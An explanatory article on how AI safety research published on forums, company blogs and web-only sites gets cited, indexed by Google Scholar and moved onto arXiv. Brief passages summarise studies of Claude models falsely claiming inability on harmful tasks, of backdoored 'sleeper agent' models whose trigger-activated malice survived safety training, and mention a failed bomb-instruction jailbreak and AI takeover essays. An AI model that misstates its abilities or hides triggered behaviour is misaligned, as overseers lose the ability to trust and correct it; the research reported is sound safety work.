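# Citing AI safety research published as forum posts, company blogs and web-only papers

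## Where is safety research published outside journals and conferences, and what must a citation do?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment research, which studies how to build systems that do what people intend. Researchers publish much of their work first on discussion forums, AI companies' research blogs and websites run by a single team. Some of these texts later become journal articles, conference papers or preprints (papers that authors make public before or without peer review). Those that exist only as web pages are web-only work. Librarians would class them as grey literature, which means research documents from outside journals, conferences and academic book publishers.

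For a journal article, an editor settles the final text, the publisher registers a permanent identifier, and databases record who cites it. A forum post gets little of this, so anyone who cites it has to do some of the publisher's work themselves.

### The kinds of publication

The Alignment Forum is the best-known forum in the field. It opened in October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. Safety researchers also post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Readers can comment on a forum post, and its author can edit it later. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI could go badly wrong, is one of the Alignment Forum's top-voted posts.

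According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, which dates from 2021, some 50 to 100 members could publish there without review. Anyone else's submission enters a queue, and the site promises a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if the answer is no. Meanwhile the post goes up on LessWrong, a larger discussion site whose team also runs the Alignment Forum, and it stays there whatever the decision. One of the signs that administrators look for is whether members are already discussing the post. LessWrong's moderators can also stop a post from going live and list it in a public section for rejected material, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains. These checks cover fit and general quality, and nobody has to work through a proof or rerun an experiment before a post is public.

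Company research blogs are written mostly by the company's own staff. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses its *Alignment Science Blog* for notes and early findings that its team does not think "warrant a full publication". A typical post, *Won't vs. Can't* (February 2025), reports that when Claude models are given a harmful version of a task they can perform, they sometimes claim to lack the ability instead of refusing. The blog also announces full-length papers, so readers cannot tell from a post's presence there whether a more formal version exists. OpenAI's similar *Alignment Research Blog* is subtitled "Informal updates from the OpenAI team".

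Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the computations inside language models, has published on a separate website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, since December 2021. The site mixes long papers with preliminary notes, exercises and videos. One of the papers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), presents evidence that a language model keeps a small set of internal representations that it can report and reason with, amid a much larger volume of automatic processing. The paper has more than ninety figures and reads like a very long journal article.

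That paper did not need a journal editor's approval, but Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on it and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the experts were neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory behind the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recall several rounds of exchanges with an Anthropic researcher in May and June 2026, while the text was still changing, partly in response to their queries. This scrutiny went further than that of many journal referees, but Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have rejected the paper.

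Lab notes on the same site are meant to be read more leniently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) asks readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". It describes a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable features. The variant averages that activity over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they did worse at picking one turn out of ten (74%, against 95% for the usual kind). A colleague edited the note. It refers to a fuller paper by the same team, so a careful author would have to decide which of the two to cite.

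Organisations also publish formal reports on their own sites. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assesses the risk from emerging forms of misalignment in the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, and Anthropic puts that risk at "very low but not fully negligible". The publisher of such a report chooses what to check and whom to ask, even when the report is about the safety of its own products, as this one is.

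Preprints are closer to the academic system. A preprint server is a website that stores papers and gives each a stable record, usually within days. The one that matters most here is arXiv, whose moderators check that each submission is a kind of document arXiv accepts but do not peer-review it. *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) is an arXiv preprint that Anthropic also lists on its blog. In it, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to act maliciously on cue and found that safety training did not remove the behaviour.

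Conference papers go through peer review, and the leading machine learning conferences have the prestige that journals have in other fields. Anyone may submit a manuscript for peer review. Researchers with relevant expertise criticise it, the authors respond, and an editor or committee accepts or rejects it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of how AI assistants flatter their users, appeared on arXiv in October 2023 and at the conference ICLR in 2024. It is also on Anthropic's blog, so three web pages lead to versions or summaries of the same work.

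The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, tested paid review on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 to one reviewer per paper for a public summary. Papers averaged about two and a half reviews, and reviewing cost roughly $850 per paper. Forum posts get no comparable review unless readers volunteer it.

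### Why authors publish on the web

The AI Alignment Forum's founders put speed first. They concede that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to organise discussion, but say a forum offers immediate publication, links that anyone can share, and "distributed rating of quality". They equate this rating with "peer review", using the quotation marks themselves. The comparison is generous, because readers can vote for a post they like without having checked it.

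Comments are a better substitute for peer review, at least for posts that attract them. OpenAI writes in its *Hello World* post that it releases promising ideas early because open discussion helps to test and refine them. Objections on a forum also stay attached to the text, where later readers can weigh them, whereas journal referees' reports are usually confidential.

Other reasons for publishing on the web have to do with format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, includes a live version of the tool the team used in its research. Readers can hover over a table of words, pin some of them and follow their ranks through the layers of the model. The paper encourages readers to explore the tool to build an intuition for the method, and a PDF could only include a still picture of it. Forum authors also say that turning a post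 into something that looks like a conference paper takes time they would rather spend on the next question. Academic researchers reply that the conversion forces authors to state their claims clearly and find out who has already made them.

Some results are too small for a paper. Anthropic's interpretability team shares some points in its updates because "we're unlikely to ever write a paper about them". OpenAI describes its blog as a place for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". A member of OpenAI's alignment team writes in *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* that such work had lacked a suitable venue, since it was often too short or informal for the main blog and most OpenAI researchers are not on LessWrong.

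Authors give these reasons, but there may be others. In the comments below that announcement, a Google DeepMind researcher said that colleagues there mostly post informal work straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The researcher doubted that a separate company site does much for readers, and saw its main value as attaching the company's brand to the research. One of the people who had suggested that DeepMind start such a site then withdrew the suggestion.

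Criticism of publishing safety research on the web comes mostly from people who want to build an alternative. The founders of the Alignment Journal grant that forums and preprint servers avoid the slowness of journals, but think that they do so "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy". They also argue that online work rarely gets deep expert review unless it is very popular. They have a journal to promote, and they give no figure for how many posts go unexamined. They too wanted quick comments from the field, though, and opened the journal to submissions in October 2026 with the fifth in a series of posts on LessWrong (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*).

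### The four jobs of a citation

A citation has to identify the work, let a reader retrieve it, specify its version and date, and credit its authors. Journals make this easy by publishing a version of record, which the Alignment Journal defines as the "definitive, unchanging form of the work". Web pages seldom have one. A citation of Anthropic's April 2025 lab notes, *Circuits Updates*, can fail to meet all four requirements.

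**Identifying the work.** The page contains three pieces: an analysis of a failed attempt to trick Claude into explaining how to make a bomb, a study of features that activate on a large share of all text, and career advice for people wanting to join the field. A reference to "Circuits Updates" could mean any of them, or a different page with the same title. Anthropic had published seventeen sets of notes under that title by November 2025, and only the month distinguishes them.

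A reference to the page depends on its web address. If Anthropic reorganised the site and left no redirect, every reference with the old address would stop working. Publishers guard against this with a DOI (digital object identifier), a registered name that links to the document's current address. When the document moves, the publisher updates the address behind the DOI. This protection lasts only as long as somebody keeps the record current. Even while the April address works, it leads to a page with three notes, so the reference must also identify the one being cited.

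A citation must identify the version and date of a web text, because the text can change after it is cited. The second note gained a comparison with two related papers on 2 May 2025, after another researcher, Neel Nanda, pointed them out. A critic who complained in April that the note ignored related work would have been right, but would look careless to a reader who checked the page in June. In this case, a dated line on the page explains the change.

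Edits can be harder to trace. When OpenAI launched its blog, a commenter on LessWrong objected to the opening sentence of *Hello World*, quoting it as "we research how we can develop and deploy increasingly capable AI". An OpenAI researcher agreed that the post should have addressed safety and said the team had updated it. The sentence now includes "safely" and a footnote. The original wording survives in *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* because the commenter happened to quote it.

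Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey wrote the first of the April notes, Chen and Josh Batson the second, and Sam Zimmerman the third. A reference that gives the author as "Anthropic" credits none of them, while one that lists all four names for the whole page wrongly credits Zimmerman with experiments and Lindsey with career advice. Batson is listed as "Joshua" as an editor of the first note and as "Josh" as an author of the second. This will not confuse a human reader, but software that matches names might treat the two as different people.

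Software matters because researchers mostly see credit through an index, a database such as Google Scholar that records scholarly works and the citations between them. An index can identify a page from its metadata tags, which are labels in the page's code that give a work's title, authors and date. LessWrong pages carry some of these tags. *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2025) has one for the title and one for the author, but the author tag holds a username without a surname. The page is a running collection of short pieces with more than a hundred comments by various people, and it has a second address on the Alignment Forum.

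An index adds a document to a work's citation count only if it includes that document and can match one of its references to the work. A post could therefore influence fifty later forum posts and still have a count of zero if the index includes none of them.

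## Can Google Scholar and other indexes find a post and count citations to it?

Google Scholar, the free search engine for academic writing that Google launched in 2004, can list forum posts and was already listing some in 2022, but it does so unreliably. Nobody outside Google knows how many posts it includes. Google is not open about its processes and offers no downloadable data, according to an essay in Commonplace (2021). It also shows at most 1,000 results for any search and refuses requests for bulk access, as it explains in Google Scholar's *Search Help*. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Google's instructions to website owners and on reports from people who have tried to get their own pages listed.

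### How a page gets in

A typical Alignment Forum post is a web page of a few thousand words, with a username at the top, links in the text where a paper would have references, and readers' comments underneath.

The first obstacle to indexing a post is the site that hosts it. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site's content to "consist primarily of scholarly articles". Journal and conference papers, technical reports, dissertations and preprints qualify, while news, magazine articles, book reviews and editorials do not. Read literally, the rule excludes LessWrong and the EA Forum, which mix research with essays, announcements and general discussion. The Alignment Forum has a better case because it covers a single research field, but many of its posts are informal too. Google does not seem to apply the rule strictly. Forum posts have appeared in the results,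 and Google writes that its robots generally try to index every paper on every website they visit. The rule may matter most as a reason Google could give for leaving a site out.

A program called a crawler then has to find the page. Google recommends that a crawler be able to reach every article from the homepage by following at most ten simple links, and warns that navigation built with JavaScript makes articles hard to find. LessWrong and the EA Forum share software that uses React, a JavaScript library, but this probably isn't a problem in practice. Gwern, the pseudonymous owner of the essay site gwern.net, commented in *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum* that crawling "doesn't seem to be a problem", and guessed that Google Scholar uses Google's ordinary web crawl.

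Visitors must also be able to see the full text or a complete abstract without signing in, closing a pop-up or scrolling down. Forum posts are free to read without an account. Many have a short summary instead of an abstract, and some have neither, but visitors can still read the full text.

Google's limit of 5MB per file leaves room for a very long text, although an interactive page that carries its data inside the file could exceed it. Google also asks for each article to have its own address, because it cannot effectively index several abstracts on one page or one paper divided among several files. An ordinary post meets this condition. Charbel-Raphaël's shortform page and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* do not, because several short pieces share an address, so Google Scholar has no good way to list one of those pieces by itself. An argument spread over a series of posts has the opposite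 problem, since Google would treat each instalment as a separate work.

Once the crawler has fetched the page, a program called a parser tries to identify the work. It does this most reliably when the page has metadata tags. Google requires the tags to give the title, the full name of at least the first author, and the year of publication. If any of these is missing, the parser treats the page as though it had no tags.

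A parser is unlikely to reject a username in the author tag just because it isn't a full name. Gwern got gwern.net into Google Scholar while writing under a pen name. A username is more likely to cause problems when other people cite the work. For example, John Wentworth posts on the Alignment Forum as johnswentworth. The page's author tag contains that username, but an academic who cites him may write "Wentworth, J." Google warns that correct references may not match a record that has incorrect details.

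If the tags are missing or incomplete, the parser relies on the page's layout. It looks for the title in the largest text at the top, and for the authors directly before or after it, in type sized between the title and the body text. For unpublished work, Google also asks for the full date on its own line. A forum post usually has a large title, but the username is usually in small type beside the date and other details. Google says its parsers can't always read such loosely defined formats accurately, and that a misread field can keep a paper out of the index.

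Google often treats documents with the same title as duplicates, so if the parser mistook a forum's name for the title of every post, many posts could disappear from the index rather than just be mislabeled. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* could disappear even if the parser read their titles correctly, because they all share the same one.

Finally, to identify references, the parser needs a section with a standard heading, such as "References" or "Bibliography", that lists formal citations without commentary. Forum authors usually link to sources mid-sentence instead. Google says that incorrect identification of references can lead to low ranking or exclusion, so the missing list may hurt the post. The works that the post discusses also gain no citations from it.

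| Google's requirement | Typical forum post |
|---|---|
| Site consists primarily of scholarly articles | Doubtful, though Google has listed posts anyway |
| Open to crawlers and readers | Passes |
| File no larger than 5MB | Passes, unless the page carries a lot of data |
| One article per address | Passes, but shortform pages fail |
| Title, author's full name and year | Depends on the site's tags and the author's username |
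| Formal reference list | Usually fails |

It is uncertain how closely Google follows these rules. In *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, Monperrus warns that the official guidelines do not seem to match what Google has built, and he calls his own advice a guess. He has seen many listed pages without abstracts. He also passes on a report that Google ignores citation tags unless one of them points to a PDF, which would rule out almost every forum post. Gwern's experience is evidence against that report, because the tags that got gwern.net listed pointed to the web page. However, Gwern had copied the tags from another researcher's sites and did not know which were necessary.

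Authors can try to get a particular post listed without any change to the forum. Google advises individuals to upload a PDF to their own website and link to it from a publications page. The PDF needs a large title on the first page, the authors' names below it and a bibliography at the end. Google expects its robots to find such a file within several weeks. Authors can also post the text to arXiv, but this takes more work and requires a moderator's approval.

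### The EA Forum's listings in 2022

In the best-documented case of forum posts entering Google Scholar, they were listed by accident and a reader noticed. *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* (Slattery, 2022) describes how EA Forum posts turned up, with the wrong titles, when he was searching for recent behavioural science to put in a newsletter. Slattery could not tell whether Google was listing every post or only some, or why one of them came top in a search for "effective altruism". Another reader replied that Alignment Forum posts had been visible in Google Scholar for some time.

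A commenter with more than ten years' experience in search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank well) attributed the wrong titles to missing metadata tags. This explanation is consistent with Google's guidelines. The commenter then used the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to one web address, and found about 48 EA Forum pages.

The number is a poor measure of how many posts Google had listed. Google Scholar cautions webmasters that the operator searches only the primary version of each paper, and that the total is usually an estimate from a small fraction of the index. It recommends searching for several dozen titles instead, which nobody in the thread reported doing. The search does suggest that Google had crawled at least some posts directly. Another commenter supposed that Google was finding them because academics had cited them, but a reference in somebody else's paper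 would not normally give Google a page at the forum's own address.

The first commenter also claimed that Google counts links to an article as citations, but Google's documentation does not support this. According to its guidelines, its parser extracts citations from the formal reference lists in papers. Links from websites are not citations in that sense, although they might help a post in an ordinary Google search.

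JP Addison, a developer of the EA Forum, was considering adding the tags but worried that Google might treat them as spam, since most of the forum's content was not academic. The commenter recommended adding them to every post and letting Google decide which were relevant, and was more than 90% confident in this advice but had no source for it. Addison was "happy to deploy the PR as-is" on that recommendation. A PR, or pull request, is code that a developer has more or less finished and is submitting for inclusion, as Addison had explained a month earlier in *What is the most pressing feature to add to the forum* (2022). The code was therefore probably ready by 13 November 2022. The discussion ends the next day and doesn't record whether it went live.

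LessWrong now has at least some of the tags, as Charbel-Raphaël's shortform page shows. The EA Forum may not have them, because the two sites share a codebase but their developers often switch a feature on for only one of them. The tags on LessWrong may also not work, since Google's parser would treat a page with title and author tags but no date tag as if it had no tags.

LessWrong's users have asked for better citation tools more than once. *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* argued that the lack of a tool for producing citations is a "non-trivial part" of why policy reports largely ignore research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Yalvacer offered no data for this guess. One reply offered to review and accept code for a menu item that would generate a citation in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. The participants still talked about getting posts into Google Scholar as a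 future step, so either LessWrong's developers added the tags later or the participants had not noticed them.

A BibTeX button saves time for an academic who has already decided to cite a post but, unlike metadata tags, does not help Google find the post or match references to it. A commenter in *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum* thought the button would be much less useful without indexing. In Yalvacer's thread, another participant suggested telling authors that people are more likely to cite them if their username is their real name. That would be free and would help with both citing and indexing.

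Forum software is an obstacle on other sites besides LessWrong. One open-access journal runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program, with each paper as a separate post. When its publishers asked how to add the tags, in *How to add Google Scholar citation meta tags to posts*, they were told they would need to have a custom plugin written.

### From a reference to a citation count

When a conference paper cites a forum post, Google Scholar can count the citation only if it has indexed the paper. Its parser must then find the paper's reference list, separate the entry for the post from the others, and match that entry to a record of the post. If all of these steps succeed, the number in the post's "Cited by" link goes up by one.

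Google groups the versions of a work and pools their citations, according to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*. An author who publishes the same text as a post and a preprint may therefore get one combined count. Monperrus reports that Google treats pages as the same work if their content is very similar, even on different sites and in different formats. An author who heavily rewrites a post for a conference could end up with two records, each with part of the citations.

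When Google Scholar finds a post only through a reference in another work, it can create an entry marked "[citation]", with no link to the text. Google introduced these entries for work that it had not found online. In 2008 it noted in Google Scholar's *Help* that much scholarly literature was still offline, and that such entries could help researchers learn of it. A forum post with this label may still be easy to find through an ordinary web search, because the label means only that Google Scholar has not connected the reference with a page that it recognises as an article.

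A bare entry can have its own citation count, but the count depends on how consistently people cite the post. If one author gives the title and a username and another gives a real name and a shortened title, the parser may create two entries and divide the citations between them. Gwern periodically merges entries by hand when Google Scholar has split one work into several, and goes through every search result for "gwern" to find people who have used material from gwern.net. Few forum authors are likely to do this.

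The parser can also attach a reference to the wrong work or fail to identify it. Google says it cannot guarantee that it will identify every reference correctly. If Google Scholar records no references to a post, a reader who looks up the post will see no "Cited by" link and may conclude that nobody has cited it. Southern Connecticut State University's library warns students against this inference, because the missing link means only that Google Scholar has no record of a citing work.

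Journals have these problems too. invisibledragon, in *Google Scholar is not picking up articles*, reported that a publisher's journal articles appeared only as bare entries, even though the publisher had checked the metadata several times. The complaint was common enough that the support forum's moderators directed people with similar problems to a single thread. A forum post may therefore be missing from Google Scholar for reasons unrelated to its informality.

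Counts can also fall, because Google Scholar drops citations when the citing papers go offline or change to a format that its parser cannot read. Google adds new papers several times a week, but usually takes six to nine months, and sometimes more than a year, to update a record it already has. If LessWrong improved its tags, a post already listed under the wrong title could keep that title for most of a year.

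### Other indexes

Each index counts only the citations in its own database, according to a UW-Whitewater student guide, so the same work usually has a different count in each. Google Scholar's count tends to be the highest. Utrecht University Library's *Google Scholar (EN)* explains that Google also counts citations in books and some non-scientific journals.

Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases whose editors and advisers choose which journals, conference proceedings and books to cover, so an ordinary forum post cannot be indexed as a work in its own right. The databases do keep the reference lists of the papers they cover, so a researcher can use them to find journal articles that cite a post. Web of Science has a cited reference search for this, and Scopus has a separate category, called secondary documents, for works that appear only in those reference lists. The researcher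 must try different spellings of the title and the author's name. The post will not show up in a normal search for research on its subject.

OpenAlex, a free index with openly licensed data, is much broader. It gathers records from repositories and from sources such as Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs for publishers. It records citations as links between works in its own database, so a reference to a post that has no record there produces no link. A post with a DOI and proper metadata is much more likely to have a record.

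Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers more than 200 million papers, which it obtains from publishers, data providers and web crawls. Its crawls could find a PDF on an author's own site, as Google Scholar's do. But it indexes academic papers, and a forum page with comments and no reference list does not look much like one. OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar are all far more likely to index a preprint than the forum page.

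Blog posts can get proper citation records without becoming preprints. Rogue Scholar (2025), an archive of science blogs, gives each post a DOI and standard metadata. It collects citations weekly from Crossref, which can match a reference to a post by its DOI instead of relying on titles and names. The system went into full operation on 4 August 2025, and Rogue Scholar's newsletter that month reported 1,392 citations of 766 posts, fewer than two per cited post. The total may include bloggers citing themselves, and the number of such citations is unknown. Still, scholarly works do cite blog posts, and an index can count those citations automatically.

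The arrangement depends on somebody supplying the metadata. Fenner (2023), describing his work on the archive, wrote that science blogs have far fewer resources than journals, so collecting the metadata has to be as painless as possible. The same is true of forums, where authors expect to publish with one click. In Yalvacer's thread, one participant doubted that DOIs were important for LessWrong, since a citation needs only a title, a link and the authors' names. That is enough for a reference list, but Crossref counts citations only to works that have DOIs.

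## What does it take to put a forum post on arXiv?

Authors can get around many of Google Scholar's obstacles by turning a forum post into a preprint, which in AI safety usually means putting it on arXiv. Uploading takes minutes, but making the text look and read like a paper can take weeks, and arXiv's volunteer moderators may still decline it.

In August 2022 Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum should also be on arXiv. Authors who had tried this replied, describing how much effort it took and whether arXiv accepted the result. They described too few works to estimate an acceptance rate, but their replies show which steps take effort.

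### The case for a copy on arXiv

Brauner argued mainly that more people would find the work. Papers on arXiv show up in Google Scholar and reach people who follow new submissions through newsletters and filtering sites. Citations from other researchers also accumulate where readers can see them. Brauner expected these to lead to more citations, since cited papers attract more readers, some of whom will cite them. He also hoped for useful feedback from outside the alignment community.

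Brauner also mentioned two smaller benefits. An arXiv paper establishes more firmly who had an idea first. He wasn't sure how much this mattered, but he worried that somebody could build a little on a forum post and claim the whole contribution. Citing arXiv also gives machine learning papers and Wikipedia articles more credibility than citing a forum.

One reader who agreed with Brauner had written evidence summaries for governments and companies as a research consultant, and had almost always excluded anything that was not in Google Scholar or a publication repository. This is only one person's practice, but it supports Brauner better than most of the replies do because it describes what a reader did rather than what an author hoped for.

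One commenter doubted that arXiv offered much besides status. They argued that someone who searches for an AI safety topic will find LessWrong and the Alignment Forum at the top of the results anyway, and that a web page is easier to browse than a PDF. That is a fair point about people who use an ordinary search engine, but it doesn't apply to those who search only academic databases or who would discount a text because of where it appeared. Another commenter wanted a way to share work without signalling membership of "a somewhat weird group".

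Brauner thought that most LessWrong posts should stay off arXiv, and that posting a copy there was most useful when the intended audience was wider than LessWrong's readers. His candidates included Joe Carlsmith's report on the existential risk from power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after it first came out, and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, which had not been posted there. For Ajeya Cotra's essay on how AI development could lead to an AI takeover, he suggested a magazine such as *MIT Technology Review* instead.

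### From one hour to 150

Brauner estimated that submission takes less than an hour if everything goes well, and that sometimes an author only needs to make a PDF of the post. He quoted David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. But Holmes had never submitted to the computer science section, and his figure covers only uploading a finished paper, not turning a post into one.

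Issa Rice logged 89 hours converting a post about why people work on agent foundations (theoretical research into how an ideal agent would reason). David Manheim, who had pushed for the conversion, spent another 20 to 60 hours on it and was surprised that the total was probably close to 150. Rice guessed that writing the original post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting the reading and thinking, most of which had happened during a related project. By these estimates, the conversion took at least seven times as long as the writing.

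Not all of those hours were needed to get onto arXiv. According to Manheim, a lot of the time went into additional text, figures and citations, which he considered real improvements. He saw no such value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most computer scientists use.

Neel Nanda spent less, but arXiv rejected his post twice. He and Tom Lieberum had studied grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly learns the general rule. Nanda printed their post to a PDF and submitted it. The moderators replied that arXiv does not accept the content type "Blog post". He was also paying someone about $200 to typeset the post in LaTeX, and arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation. Nanda thought the lack of explanation was fair, since arXiv must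 get a lot of submissions, but he took the rejections as evidence that copying posts to arXiv is not easy.

The subject probably didn't cause the rejections. One commenter had heard that Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had a positive impression of the analysis, and several people blamed the formatting. Formatting explains the first rejection better than the second. arXiv warns people whose work it has declined to expect closer scrutiny next time, so the careless first submission may have hurt the chances of the more careful second one, although nobody outside arXiv can confirm this.

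The research eventually reached arXiv in January 2023, when Nanda and four co-authors posted *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The ICLR conference accepted it that year. The paper explains how a small network learned to do clock arithmetic by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. Nanda and his co-authors had developed the work into a conference paper by then, so arXiv's acceptance does not mean that its moderators had changed their minds about the post. The paper is normally the right source to cite for the findings, and the post for anything that appears only there.

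Steven Byrnes also paid someone to write scripts that converted *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, his series of posts on AI that works like a brain, into a PDF. arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. Byrnes thought of three possible reasons: the single-column layout, the casual tone with its funny pictures, and the content, which crossed disciplines and had little mathematics. He put the PDF on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free repository for research of all kinds.

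| Work | Reported cost of conversion | Outcome at arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's post on agent foundations | About 150 hours | Accepted |
| Post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target | About 100 hours | Accepted |
| Report on a series of posts about modelling AI risk | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 | Accepted |
| Grokking post, printed to PDF | Almost nothing | Rejected as "Blog post" |
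| Grokking post, typeset in LaTeX | About $200 | Rejected without explanation |
| Byrnes's series | Hired help, cost unstated | Rejected without explanation |

Manheim was involved in all three accepted works, so his skill at preparing papers may explain some of the difference. LaTeX wasn't essential. He prepared the modelling report without it, using screenshots for the diagrams, and another commenter had no trouble with a Word document formatted to look like a LaTeX paper. Acceptance is weak evidence of quality, since arXiv took a paper that Manheim admitted posting even though he considered it "poorly researched garbage".

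### How good should a post be?

Dan Hendrycks, who had put a lot of his own safety research on arXiv, wanted only the forums' "very best content" to go there. His rule of thumb was that a post probably does not belong on arXiv unless its content took more than 300 hours of work. Even that much work might not be enough, since moderators had reminded some professors that they would likely reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. Hendrycks also thought that most people's first research project would fall short.

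Manheim strongly agreed, but whether his own examples meet the threshold depends on how much of the earlier thinking one counts. Rice's post and its conversion took fewer than 170 hours in total. The Goodhart's law post took well under 300 hours of specific work, although its authors had spent much longer thinking about the subject. Manheim also suggested a test based on upvotes. Posts about alignment with more than 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum, or more than 100 on LessWrong, would probably get through.

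Moderators look for original and substantive research that is self-contained and of interest to the field. They also expect a neutral tone and the usual sections, figures and references. They don't consider votes or see how long the work took, so a clean experiment that took two weeks could meet their standard when a rambling essay that took a year does not. Hendrycks's number is probably most useful as a warning to someone whose post took a weekend.

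His other worry, about "making the arXiv moderators mad at us", seems better founded now. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, complained that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. A large number of hastily converted forum posts would add to those delays. It is less clear that they would damage the reputation of safety research as a whole, because arXiv's warning about closer scrutiny concerns individual submitters.

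One commenter thought the damage had already been done, and accused the moderators of refusing AI safety work and disliking independent researchers without a PhD. Manheim had never experienced this, even when he submitted without an affiliation. The commenter also said that rejections could not be appealed. arXiv now considers appeals, but it gives no feedback with its decision and sometimes requires a journal to accept the paper first.

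### The unfinished export button

Much of this work is mechanical, and LessWrong came close to automating some of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, commented on Brauner's post that he had mostly built a feature to export any post as an academic-looking PDF with its own link. He had shelved it after hitting an obstacle, but offered to finish it if enough people were interested.

Nanda said he would love a feature that made PDFs of forum posts. Others asked for the LaTeX source as well, so that they could tone down their forum language before submitting. Habryka expected this to be easy, since he was already planning to typeset the PDFs in TeX, the system underlying LaTeX. Somebody later asked when the feature might be ready, and nobody answered. In the meantime, another user shared a short script that made rougher PDFs, which the user had written to read posts on paper.

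Hendrycks doubted that arXiv would accept automatically exported posts, because he thought submissions should follow the format of a major machine learning conference. arXiv's rejection of Byrnes's submission suggests that Hendrycks was right. Google Scholar's requirements might have been easier to meet because it has no moderators, as long as the export feature also turned a post's links into a bibliography.

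AI models can now do this kind of conversion, so the mechanical part takes less time than people reported in 2022. But a model asked to turn forty links into a reference list may invent some of the details. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a year's suspension from arXiv if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that do not exist. Anyone who converts a post this way should check every entry by hand.

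### arXiv's rules in late 2026

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since Brauner wrote, mainly because of AI-generated papers.

New submitters need an endorsement before their first paper in a subject category. In 2022 an academic email address was often enough, and Brauner advised people to use one. According to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time submitters have needed the support of an established arXiv author in the same field since 21 January 2026, but people who have already posted in that section are exempt. arXiv's general guidance still mentions automatic endorsements based partly on affiliation, so a university address may still help, but newcomers will probably have to find an endorser.

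The author sends the endorser a six-character code, which the endorser enters on arXiv's website. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area, and arXiv counts only those submitted between three months and five years ago. They should know the author or look at the paper, and check that it fits the subject area, but they do not have to verify the results. arXiv suggests approaching people whose papers the submission cites, and each abstract page has a link that shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. This works badly for someone who has cited mostly forum posts. Brauner offered to endorse people himself or find others who would, so authors with friends in the field should be able to get an endorsement. Independent researchers who know nobody in the field have the most difficulty.

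**Review and position papers.** A review paper surveys existing work, and a position paper argues for a view. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered either kind only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it (arXiv, *Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder reports that arXiv says it never officially accepted these papers and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology.

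Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month. arXiv says this is because AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

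Rejected submissions count towards the limit of two. According to 闻乐 (2026), a separate limit, in place since 2024, is three active submissions per person at once. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, as telescoper (2026) points out, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

arXiv calls the cap a stopgap. It did not reduce the total in its first month, when arXiv received about 42,000 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That doesn't mean the cap has failed, since its purpose is to share out the moderators' time more fairly, and the monthly total doesn't measure that.

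### What the rules mean for different authors

Putting a forum post on arXiv has become harder since 2022, most of all for conceptual posts. Hendrycks recommended putting conceptual and philosophical work in Computers and Society, but this category is part of the computer science section, so the rule on position papers applies there too. A post that defines a problem precisely and proves something about it should still count as research, but one that argues that a certain kind of AI would be dangerous looks more like a position paper, even if the argument is original.

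arXiv might now turn away some of Brauner's own candidates. A moderator could reasonably classify Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* or Carlsmith's report as a position paper and tell the author to come back after peer review. Getting the work onto arXiv would then take months, rather than an hour or even 150 hours. The author could try the Alignment Journal, for example, but arXiv does not promise to take everything that a journal has accepted.

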